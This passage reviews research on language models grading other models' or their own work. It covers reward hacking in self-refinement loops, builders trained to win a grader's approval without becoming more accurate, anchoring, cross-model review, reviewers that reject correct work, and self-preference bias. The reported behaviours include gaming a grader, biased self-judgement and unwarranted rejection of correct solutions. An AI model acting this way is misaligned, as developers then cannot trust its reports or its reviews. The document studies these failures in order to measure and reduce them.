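In a revision loop, the grader comments, the builder rewrites, and the conversation grows with every round. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of such a loop in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using GPT-3.5 as both author and grader to revise 23 college application essays over five rounds. Three human readers scored each version from 1 to 10 with the same rubric as the model. The grader's scores rose, while the human scores stalled and then fell in the last round.

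Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 grade each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, and those scores stayed close to the human ones. The model could evidently grade the essays reasonably well without that history. This doesn't prove that a fresh grader would stay accurate if its scores guided the revisions, because in this test they never did.

Pan and colleagues then varied how much history the author and the grader saw, giving each either one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number of rounds, there was a clear gap between the grader's scores and the human ones, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even though one of the two saw more text than in the one-round condition. They suspect that shared history leads the author and the grader to misread the rubric in the same way. With GPT-4,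 the gap was smaller and the human scores did improve in later rounds.

Later work found similar inflation without a shared conversation, when the grader's verdicts were used to train the builder. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems, graded its own answers and was then trained to prefer those it had accepted. The share of its answers that passed grading rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou had kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. When the model could reason, it was right far more often, and the gap between its pass rate and its accuracy was under nine percentage points.

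Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models against graders of different sizes. Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four points. In one solution, the builder correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The grader, a model several times larger than the builder, accepted the solution.

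The history can also make a grader too harsh. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) told graders that a text was a revision and gave them a fake earlier score, chosen at random from below the pass mark. Seven of eight models then gave lower scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 on a five-point scale. The effect was weakest for code review.

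In a second test, GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 business messages that another model had misclassified. It corrected 21.6% of them when it didn't see the earlier label and 11.3% when it did. An instruction to ignore earlier verdicts helped with labels like these but not with scores, so Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving the verdicts out where possible.

Scores can also rise in a loop even if the grader is unbiased. A system that tries many changes and keeps whatever scores best on a small test set will keep some that scored well by luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) found that selecting changes this way overstated the final version's accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Grading the final version in a new session won't reveal this error if it uses the same test items.

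### Grading first and reading the reasoning second

The case for showing the reasoning is strongest when the grader is much more capable than the builder and false passes have serious consequences. Reasoning can also reveal problems that the artifact doesn't show, such as a test that the builder skipped. When the two models are about equally capable, hiding the reasoning looks safer on this evidence.

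A two-stage procedure might keep some of each benefit. First, a grader in a new session reads the request and the artifact, lists the faults with evidence for each, and records a grade. It then reads the builder's reasoning and may add or withdraw faults. The developer keeps the grades from before and after this step and can see what the reasoning changed.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this exact procedure. The closest experiments require a grader to solve the problem itself before it may use the builder's answer. When Zhou told Qwen3-4B to recompute the answer while looking at the builder's, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%, although the builder's answer was visible throughout. The method depends on the grader's ability to solve the problems, and Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of these. On programming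 problems, the method made a smaller grader slightly worse, because most of that grader's own solutions were wrong.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested a stronger grader, Claude Opus 4.8, and found that making it write its own solution first can reduce or increase its grading errors. (Gozel is founding a company that assesses graders.) Another model wrote 96 programs per run, with each batch building on the two best-scoring programs from the previous batch. On a task about merging intervals, 90 programs in one run and 93 in another scored highly but failed hidden tests. In one verdict, Claude quoted the faulty line and gave it as a reason for full marks. When Claude had to write its own solution first, the number of high-scoring programs that failed hidden tests fell to 0 in both runs. On a task about reading durations, that number rose from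 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because Claude's own solution was wrong.

Even the success may be partly luck, since Claude solved the interval task in only one of three separate attempts. Gozel also checked 24 default grader set-ups in eight popular evaluation tools, and none required the grader to commit to an answer first.

An essay or a design document has no single answer to match, so the grader would have to commit to its list of faults instead. If the second stage presents the reasoning as a reply in the same conversation, the grader is in the position in which Kim and Khashabi's models gave way most. Moving to a new session that includes the first grade risks the anchoring that Kapetanovic and colleagues measured. The second stage also should not rely only on notes from the first. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026) tested a grader that made its final decision from a fixed record, without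 the original answers, and found that this made grading worse.

A safer design would give the second stage the artifact, the reasoning, and the list of faults without the grade, and would require checkable evidence for every change. A similar rule has worked for builders that receive criticism. Before replying to a complaint, coding agents in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) recorded which claims about their code they had tested. This cut unnecessary edits after mistaken complaints by 38% to 60%, and in a separate test one agent still tried to fix all 11 real bugs that users reported.

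*Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a stricter rule for code, under which work is finished only if the reviewer finds no flaws on the first pass and a second model, the critic, agrees without discussion. A persuasive defence therefore can't get faulty work accepted, but a mistaken objection will send correct work back for another revision.

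## Experiments with a different model as the reviewer

A grader may have the same weights as the builder even if it runs in a new session or can't see the builder's reasoning. Using a different model as the grader avoids this, but the two models usually also differ in ability, which makes these experiments hard to interpret.

### Song's four kinds of independence

Song describes a reviewer's relation to the builder with four yes-or-no properties:

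| Independence | What it requires | An arrangement that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The reviewer hasn't seen the conversation that produced the artifact | Review in the builder's session |
| Time | The reviewer reads the artifact once and has no memory of earlier rounds | A second review in the same session |
| Structure | The reviewer doesn't work under the builder, so it has no reason to defer to it | An assistant that the builder's session starts and directs |
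| Model | The reviewer is a different model, usually from another developer | The builder's model in a new session |

A developer can also withhold the original request in combination with any of these. Song's earlier experiments varied only the first three properties and always used the builder's own model as the reviewer.

### Three outside reviewers

Song tested the fourth by going back to the 30 Korean artifacts with 150 planted errors and the four kinds of review by Claude Opus 4.6, which had also built the artifacts. The new reviewers were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each reviewed every artifact three times with the request and three times without it. Together with Claude's four kinds of review, this made ten conditions of 90 sessions each, or 900 in total.

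| Reviewer | What it read | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Request and artifact | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Artifact | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Artifact | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | Artifact | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Artifact | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and artifact | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
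| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and artifact | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |

None of the six outside conditions differed significantly from Claude in a new session. The experiment used only 30 artifacts and a crude matching program, so this result doesn't show that they are equally good.

The averages combine types of artifact that had different results. On the technical tutorials, all six conditions with an outside reviewer (F1 of 30.1% to 42.1%) beat all four with the same model as reviewer (17.4% to 24.5%). On code, Claude in a new session scored 40.7% and the best outside reviewer scored 37.2%. There are only ten artifacts of each type and Song gives no margins of error, so this pattern needs to be tested again.

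An outside reviewer also has its own gaps in knowledge. Song attributes 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false findings to such gaps. In 136 of them, the reviewer reported that a feature or tool specific to the builder's model didn't exist. These counts are rough because they come from a keyword search.

### How much a second reviewer adds

Two reviewers with similar scores may still find different errors. In the first run, Claude in a new session found 56 of the 150 planted errors, GPT-5.4 found 64 from the artifact alone, and 35 of these were the same. Together they found

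56 + 64 − 35 = 85 errors, or 56.7%

Claude and GPT-5.4 both found 35 of the errors, Claude alone found 21, GPT-5.4 alone found 29, and both missed 65. Their Jaccard index, the number of errors both models found divided by the number at least one found, is 35/85 = 41.2%.

Two Claude reviews in new sessions together found 64 errors (42.7%), and the mixed pair's 14-point advantage over them is statistically significant. But a single GPT-5.4 review also found 64, so the mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 is a stronger reviewer, not because the two models differ. The fair comparison is with two GPT-5.4 reviews, which found 76 of 145 errors on the 29 artifacts where no session failed, while the mixed pair found 82. That 4.1-point gain has a confidence interval from −2.1 to 10.3, so it could easily be due to chance.

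The first run was Claude's best. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, compared with 30.0% to 42.7% for Claude pairs. In the first run, adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

With a Jaccard index of 41.2%, the two reviewers overlapped more than independent reviewers would. If GPT-5.4's chance of finding an error had not depended on whether Claude found it, they would have shared about 56 × 64/150 = 24 errors instead of 35, and found 96 in total. The extra overlap fits the correlated errors described in the theory section. The index can be low simply because one reviewer finds few errors. If one reviewer finds 50 errors and another finds ten of them, the index is 20%, even though the second reviewer has added nothing. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest overlap with Claude, 36.5%,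 and also the lowest recall.

### Exchanging builder and reviewer

Song used one builder and one outside reviewer at each level of ability, so the data can't separate the effect of ability from the effect of using a different model. Separating them requires each model to both build and review. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran all four pairings of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as builder and reviewer on 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, couldn't run code, and had to return a final program.

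| Builder | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

A different model is not necessarily a better reviewer than the model that wrote the draft. GPT-5.5 made Claude's drafts significantly worse when it reviewed them. It broke 13 correct drafts, and Claude had left only ten wrong ones, so even fixing all ten would not have made up for the damage. Claude greatly improved GPT-5.5's drafts, but the result was 104 correct programs, two fewer than Claude wrote alone.

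The prompt probably made the damage worse, because the reviewer always had to return a program and never had to decide first whether the draft needed changing. In one case GPT-5.5 replaced a working method based on a sorted list with one based on a heap, another way of storing ordered data, and the new program failed the tests. Xiang and colleagues read only a selection of cases, but in those, helpful reviews repaired one detail and harmful ones started again.

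Using a different model as the grader does seem to matter on average across many pairs. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 21 models from four families judge their own and one another's answers on nine benchmarks. They measured how much more often accepted answers were correct than answers in general. This gain was largest when the grader and builder came from different families, smaller within a family, and smallest when a model judged its own answers. Across pairs of different models, graders accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the builder's.

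Part of the gap in gains arises because strong models have less room to improve. A builder that is right 90% of the time can gain at most ten points, and the other families include much weaker builders. Lu and colleagues also suggest that a separate check finds fewer errors in Qwen3 models' answers because these models already check themselves while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appear in 96% of their outputs, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. But neither explanation accounts well for the wrong answers that graders accept from models like themselves.

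Changing the reviewer helps very little with the errors that current coding agents leave behind. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ten models each reviewed 2,180 implementations without knowing who wrote them. The same ten models had written the code, and each contributed 109 wrong implementations, each paired with a correct one for the same request. The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6 were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Overall the reviewers were right 53% of the time, and no model's Youden's J exceeded 0.15. These errors are hard to catch, because the agents had submitted the faulty code as finished, but they are also the ones a developer most wants a reviewer to catch.

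### Reviewers that reject correct work

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tracked what happened after each rejection. The builder, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems with numerical answers and got 52 right. Three models then reviewed all 100 solutions: the builder's own model; gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI; and Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. If a reviewer rejected a solution, the builder read the criticism and revised the solution once. A program compared the final answers with the answer key.

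| | Builder's own model | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions rejected | 41 of 48 | 27 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Correct solutions rejected | 18 of 52 | 1 of 52 | 0 of 52 |
| Wrong answers made right | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Right answers made wrong | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |

The builder's own model had higher recall than gpt-oss-20b (0.85 against 0.56), but it also rejected 35% of the correct solutions, while gpt-oss-20b rejected 2%. Only the gain from gpt-oss-20b was significant, but the difference between 64% and 58% was not.

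So self-review here was too harsh, while Lu and colleagues found it too lenient. The harshness did little damage because the builder returned the same correct answer after 15 of the 18 false rejections. In the other three cases, it changed the correct answer to a wrong one. In one of these, the reviewer rejected a count of circles as based on a flawed assumption, and the builder changed its answer from 17 to 7. If all 18 answers had become wrong, final accuracy would have been 43%, lower than with no review.

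Two features of the set-up weaken the comparison. Because of a provider's usage limit, Tanveer showed every reviewer only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, with a note that earlier steps were missing. A reviewer that sees only the end of an argument may reject it as unsupported, which could explain some of the harshness. Also, 16% of the reviews by gpt-oss-20b were unreadable, and Tanveer counted them as acceptances. That can only have lowered its recall, but it may also have hidden false rejections. In the worst case, which is unlikely, there would have been 17 false rejections instead of one, and the clearest difference between the two reviewers would disappear.

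The same thing can happen in a working system if it treats a crashed review as an approval. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) proposes counting a review only if the system can show that the reviewer received all the material and returned a usable response.

Tanveer's experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ability either, despite the paper's title. Each level of ability is again represented by a single model, and the two outside reviewers come from different model families.

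The wording of the prompt can also make a reviewer harsh. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models over 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program, and asked whether the program met its description, without letting the models run it. On the HumanEval problems, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, 58.5% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73.2% when it had to explain and supply a fix. Its false pass rate fell only from 2.4% to zero. The increase in false rejections was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 26.2% to 36.0%, and asking Mistral Small for an explanation made it slightly less strict.

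Nearly half of the 4,190 explanations for false rejections (48.2%) were general claims that the logic was wrong, often without an input that would show the failure. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the description. Tanveer's reviewers also had to write a criticism with each rejection, which may have pushed them toward false rejections too.

Jin and Chen then used the proposed fix to check the rejection. They ran the original program and the fixed one on the same tests, and overturned the rejection if both passed and behaved alike, or if only the original passed. The average false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, with a small rise in false passes for most models. However, the tests included the benchmark's own, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with weaker tests. A developer with tests that good could just run them on the original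 program.

### When finding more errors improves the work

Most review experiments stop at the list of findings. Tanveer's counts make it possible to see what happens next. If w is the share of work that is wrong before review, then

change in accuracy = w × recall × repair rate − (1 − w) × false rejection rate × damage rate

The repair rate is the share of rightly rejected work that the builder makes correct, and the damage rate is the share of wrongly rejected work that it spoils. For review by the builder's own model, this gives

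0.48 × 0.85 × 0.22 − 0.52 × 0.35 × 0.17 ≈ 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.06

or six points. For gpt-oss-20b, the damage term is zero and the gain is 0.48 × 0.56 × 0.44 ≈ 0.12. The builder's own model found 14 more wrong solutions than gpt-oss-20b did, yet the builder repaired three fewer. The extra ones may have been on problems that the builder couldn't solve however often it tried.

Damage to correct answers matters more when the builder is better. If self-review repaired wrong answers and damaged correct ones at the same rates with a builder that was right 95% of the time, it would gain about one point from repairs and lose more than five from damage. GPT-5.5's review of Claude's drafts went wrong in much the same way.

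Which reviewer is better also depends on what the developer does with rejected work. If the developer keeps only the solutions that pass, without any revision, the harsh reviewer, the builder's own model, is the better filter. Of the 41 solutions it accepted, 34 were correct (83%), compared with 51 of 72 (71%) for gpt-oss-20b. This assumes the developer can do without the other 59 solutions or have the builder try those problems again from scratch. Lu and colleagues measured the second approach, where the builder produces new answers until the grader accepts one. After a false rejection, the builder has to try again, but it isn't given a mistaken argument.

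Revision often turns one wrong answer into another. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) studied debates between copies of a model and review by the builder's own model, across 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method. When a model changed its answer, the new answer was wrong 53% to 94% of the time. They count any change as a detection, although a model may change an answer without noticing an error.

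Accuracy can rise even when most changes end in a wrong answer, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. Nilayam and colleagues conclude that more agents or more rounds can't raise accuracy in that case, but in their own debates on competition mathematics, 84% of GPT-4.1's changes ended wrong and its accuracy still rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. In Tanveer's experiment, half of the changes that gpt-oss-20b prompted ended wrong, and accuracy rose by 12 points.

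Review lowers accuracy when it changes right answers. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.5%, even though about a third of its changes produced a right answer. Many of the other changes must therefore have replaced right answers. Nilayam and colleagues put such cases at under 2% of changes, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in accuracy.

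A correct criticism doesn't help if the builder ignores it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising copies of gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 olympiad problems. In the first, a planner, a solver and a reviewer worked in sequence. In the second, three copies with equal roles discussed a shared answer, and all three had to approve it.

| | Separate reviewer | Shared discussion |
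|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticisms that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Useful criticisms that led to a repair | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers kept after a false warning | 92% | 71% |
| Correct on first submission | 72.8% | 78.6% |

The separate reviewer was more precise but helped less, because the solver usually kept its answer. This also protected correct answers from false warnings, as it did in Tanveer's experiment. The two designs differ in too many ways to attribute the result only to how often the solver accepted the reviewer's criticism. The discussion also used about 50% more tokens.

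Yang and colleagues also tried to get the solver to act on more of the criticism. When it had to acknowledge each criticism, useful criticisms changed the answer even less often, 17.5% of the time, and first-submission accuracy fell to 71.0%. The solver could follow the instruction by writing a sentence without changing its answer. Putting the criticism directly into the material the solver was working from raised accuracy to 74.5%.

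Criticism helps more when it is reliable and specific. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, agents worked through 20 successive requests on one project, and hidden tests checked each result. When agents were told only that verification had failed and got one chance to repair their work, the share of projects that finished with every test passing rose from 51% to 59%. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, telling the agent once which tests had failed helped about as much as three rounds of telling it only that verification had failed.

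The researchers then added false alarms for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. About 98% of the needless repair rounds left the work passing, but the failures from the rest accumulated over 20 requests. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most two points, while rejecting one in two erased most of the gain. The strict model reviewers in the same study rejected about half of the correct code and, unlike the hidden tests, also accepted some of the faulty code.

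## Self-preference measured against known answers

Lu and colleagues found that models gain least from judging their own answers. One possible cause is self-preference, in which a grader favours text that its own model wrote, even in a new session and with no label identifying the writer. Self-preference is hard to measure because the grader's own work may be better, as may be true of Kimi K2.6's story ingredients.

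Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, defined self-preference as giving one's own outputs higher scores when human annotators consider them no better than others'. However, they measured it using only the evaluator's scores. If GPT-4 gave a Claude 2 summary 2.0 and its own summary of the same article 3.0, they recorded 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4 for the Claude summary. That 0.4 could result from bias or from GPT-4 having written a better summary.

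They also tested self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others. GPT-4 and Llama 2 both did better than chance, although Llama 2 couldn't tell its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When the researchers trained models further, self-preference rose linearly with self-recognition. This suggests that models favour their own text partly because they recognise it, but doesn't show how much of the preference is undeserved.

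### Separating justified votes from harmful ones

A year later, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, moved the question to tasks with answer keys: mathematics problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and short programs. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, in both orders. The researchers then looked at questions on which exactly one of the two answers was right, and calculated two numbers:

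justified share = votes for its own correct answer / all votes for its own answer

harmful rate = votes for its own wrong answer / all cases where its own answer was wrong and the other was right

On the mathematics problems, 96.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were justified. Yet when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. Suppose there are 100 questions on which only one of the two answers is right, and the model's answer is right on 95 of them. If it votes for itself on 93 of those 95 and on four of the other five, then 93 of its 97 votes for itself are justified, but it has missed four of its five errors.

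Models that answered more questions correctly were also more accurate graders, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across tasks. But on mathematics and knowledge questions, the stronger models had higher harmful rates.

Many tasks have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used "gold judgments" from other graders as a substitute for true quality. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2025) also used third-party ratings, in a statistical model that controls for quality.

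Chae and colleagues also analysed the unlabelled scores for story ingredients, using a statistical model to separate self-preference from the effects of a grader's strictness and the quality of its own work. Before any correction, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored their own sets of ingredients significantly higher than others' sets, while Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B scored theirs significantly lower. The statistical model estimated that graders gave their own sets an average bonus of 0.18 points on the seven-point scale. The bonus fell to 0.003 when the researchers left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave most sets one of two adjacent scores.

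Graders like these can appear biased even if they aren't. If a grader scores everything about the same and the other graders give its work low scores, it will appear to overrate itself in the statistical model. A version of the model that kept all ten graders and let the bonus differ between them also found no significant average bonus. The bonus varied widely between graders, however, so individual graders may still be biased in opposite directions.

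### Replacing the grader's answer with another model's

An answer key doesn't fully isolate self-preference. When a grader's own answer is wrong, the question is probably one it finds hard, and it may be unable to tell which answer is right. If it guesses, it will choose its own wrong answer half the time, which gives a harmful rate of 50% without any favouritism.

In January 2026, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, proposed a way to separate the two. They take questions on which the grader's answer is worse than a reference answer from another model, and record the probability that the grader votes for its own answer, averaged over both orders. They then replace the grader's answer with a stand-in, an answer from a third model that is also worse than the reference, and ask again. If several stand-ins are available, they average the results.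 The measure of self-preference is the difference:

excess = average of (probability of voting for its own worse answer − probability of voting for the stand-in)

Here is an invented example with three questions that the grader got wrong and the reference model got right:

| Question | Vote for own wrong answer | Vote for stand-in's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 84% | 6 points |
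| 2 | 55% | 57% | −2 points |
| 3 | 35% | 24% | 11 points |
| Average | 60% | 55% | 5 points |

The grader chose its own wrong answer 60% of the time (the harmful rate), but it would have chosen another model's wrong answer 55% of the time, so only five percentage points of the harmful rate are due to self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this to their own reruns of four earlier studies, mostly with models from 2024. Across the 54 combinations of grader and dataset in the main results, the excess was still significantly above zero in 28 and was zero or negative in 21. In its headline result, the paper attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to uncertainty. That figure is the average percentage reduction across 50 of the combinations, and some reductions exceed 100% because the excess was negative. Averaging the rates directly gives a similar result, with a mean harmful rate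 of 38.8% and a mean excess of 4.8 points.

The graders really did choose their own worse answers, so the figure doesn't mean that earlier studies had found nine-tenths too many bad verdicts. But the graders would usually have chosen another model's worse answer too. Where the excess was significant, it averaged about ten points, enough to matter in a close comparison.

The other four combinations come from a rerun of the 2024 summary experiment. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose their own worse summaries 47% to 50% of the time, but chose the stand-ins 18 to 23 points more often, so the original evidence for self-preference seems to disappear. However, the stand-ins for GPT-4 included summaries from the newer models DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The matching ensures only that both summaries were worse than the reference. A stand-in could still be better than GPT-4's own summary, which would hide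 some self-preference.

The correction also changes which graders look most biased. These are four of the eight graders on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests:

| Grader | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

Qwen2.5-0.5B had the highest harmful rate of the eight models and no excess, as guessing would produce. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest harmful rate but the second-highest excess. It chose its own worse answers about twice as often as other models' worse answers.

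Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models favoured their own wrong answers more, even after the correction. On the knowledge questions, the excess was 2.8 points for the 3B model, 10.3 for 7B, 12.9 for 14B, 17.1 for 32B and 19.3 for 72B.

The choice of stand-in matters for some graders. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis twice, once using only stand-ins that gave the same wrong answer as the grader and once using only the two models closest to it in accuracy. The overall pattern held, but the average excess for Llama 3.3 70B went from 4.4 points with all stand-ins to 13.5 with the first restriction and 2.1 with the second.

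### Choosing between answers of equal quality

Another approach is to compare only answers that are about equally good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) did this with 20 models' answers to 100 questions from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. When three human experts grouped similar answers by quality, their groups agreed with this rule on 79.8% of pairs, most of which were deliberately chosen to be close.

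Each model then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, in both orders. A vote for its own answer counted only if the model chose it both times. The researchers subtracted a baseline from pairs written entirely by other models, in which they named one answer as the target and counted how often the grader chose it both times:

self-preference = share of pairs where it chose its own answer twice − share of outside pairs where it chose the target twice

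LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%, a self-preference of −22.9 points. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured those of others, and three showed no significant preference.

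Yang and colleagues then checked whether better graders were less biased. They gave each model 100 pairs with a clear quality difference, and 13 of the 20 models chose the better answer at least 80% of the time. Six of those 13 still favoured their own answers by more than eight points, and four favoured others' by more than eight, so a developer can't assume that a capable grader is fair. There was also no clear relation between bias and the quality of a model's own answers.

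A grader that judges poorly can also have a bias near zero. Llama 3.2 3B's bias was −0.1 points, but it was right on only 51 of the 100 easy pairs, and its choice almost always changed when the order did. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, also did little better than chance on the easy pairs, which is surprising for such strong models. The prompt allowed only a one-letter reply, which may explain their poor results.

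The baseline is flawed too, because it doesn't remove general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, although Yang and colleagues intended it to. Either answer in an outside pair can be the target, so a consistent choice will match the target half of the time, whatever the grader prefers. The baseline is therefore about half the share of pairs on which the grader is consistent, so it corrects for position bias but not for general preferences. If LongCat favors detailed answers and also writes them, it will appear to favor its own. Checking how often other graders choose LongCat's answers in the same pairs would help to separate self-preference from a preference for detail.

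### Grading against a rubric

A rubric leaves a grader less freedom than a choice between two essays, so it might also leave less room for self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 models. Some criteria were formatting rules that a program can check, such as "no commas", and others were hidden tests for programming problems. The researchers compared how often a grader passed criteria that the work had actually failed:

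ratio = false pass rate on its own work / average false pass rate on work from other model families

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For medical advice, which has no answer key, a majority vote of five graders served as the reference.

| Grader | Formatting rules | Code tests | Medical criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
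| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

On the formatting rules, 11 of the 12 graders had ratios above 1, but only two were significantly above 1. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.48 to 2.53. On the code tests, most graders had ratios significantly above 1.

GPT-5's ratio of 20.15 partly reflects how good it is at this task. It was right in 97% of its verdicts on the code tests, so it can't have passed many of the other models' failures, and that small denominator makes the ratio large. GPT-5's own failures may also be subtler than those of weaker models. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all 12 graders misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio still ranged from 7 to 15 in the three groups that were hardest to grade, so difficulty explains only part of it.

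On the medical criteria, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points out of 100 more than the reference did, after allowing for its usual strictness. Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11 points more. The reference vote included a model from every family, which probably makes these figures too low. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy. It was also stronger on negative criteria such as "Is overly verbose", where meeting the criterion lowers the score.

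On the formatting rules, graders showed much more self-preference when choosing between two answers than when using rubrics, perhaps because seeing both answers makes it easier for a grader to identify its own. But rubrics were no better than asking for a single score.

Pombal and colleagues also tested self-recognition by asking nine of the graders whether they had written each output. On the code tests, the ratio was 1.88 for a grader's own programs that it recognised and 0.72 for those it didn't. This fits the 2024 finding, but it is only a correlation. If a program looks right to a grader, the grader may both say it wrote the program and pass it for that reason.

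### One set of verdicts, several amounts of bias

These measures can give very different results for the same verdicts. Suppose a grader compares its own answers with a rival's on 200 questions that exactly one of the two models got right. The grader was right on 150 of them, and it votes for its own answer on 135 of those. On the other 50, it votes for its own wrong answer 30 times. When a stand-in's wrong answers replace its own on those 50, it votes for the stand-in 25 times.

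| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes for itself | 165/200 | 82.5% |
| Votes for itself beyond its share of correct answers | 82.5% − 75% | 7.5 points |
| Justified share | 135/165 | 81.8% |
| Harmful rate | 30/50 | 60% |
| Excess over stand-in | 60% − 50% | 10 points |
| Ratio of false passes | 60%/50% | 1.2 |

This grader chooses its own answers more than 80% of the time and is right about them more than 80% of the time. The 7.5 points in the second row combine two opposite errors. The grader's 30 votes for its own wrong answers add 15 points, and its 15 votes against its own correct answers subtract 7.5. A grader that made more of both errors could score zero on this measure and still be very unreliable.

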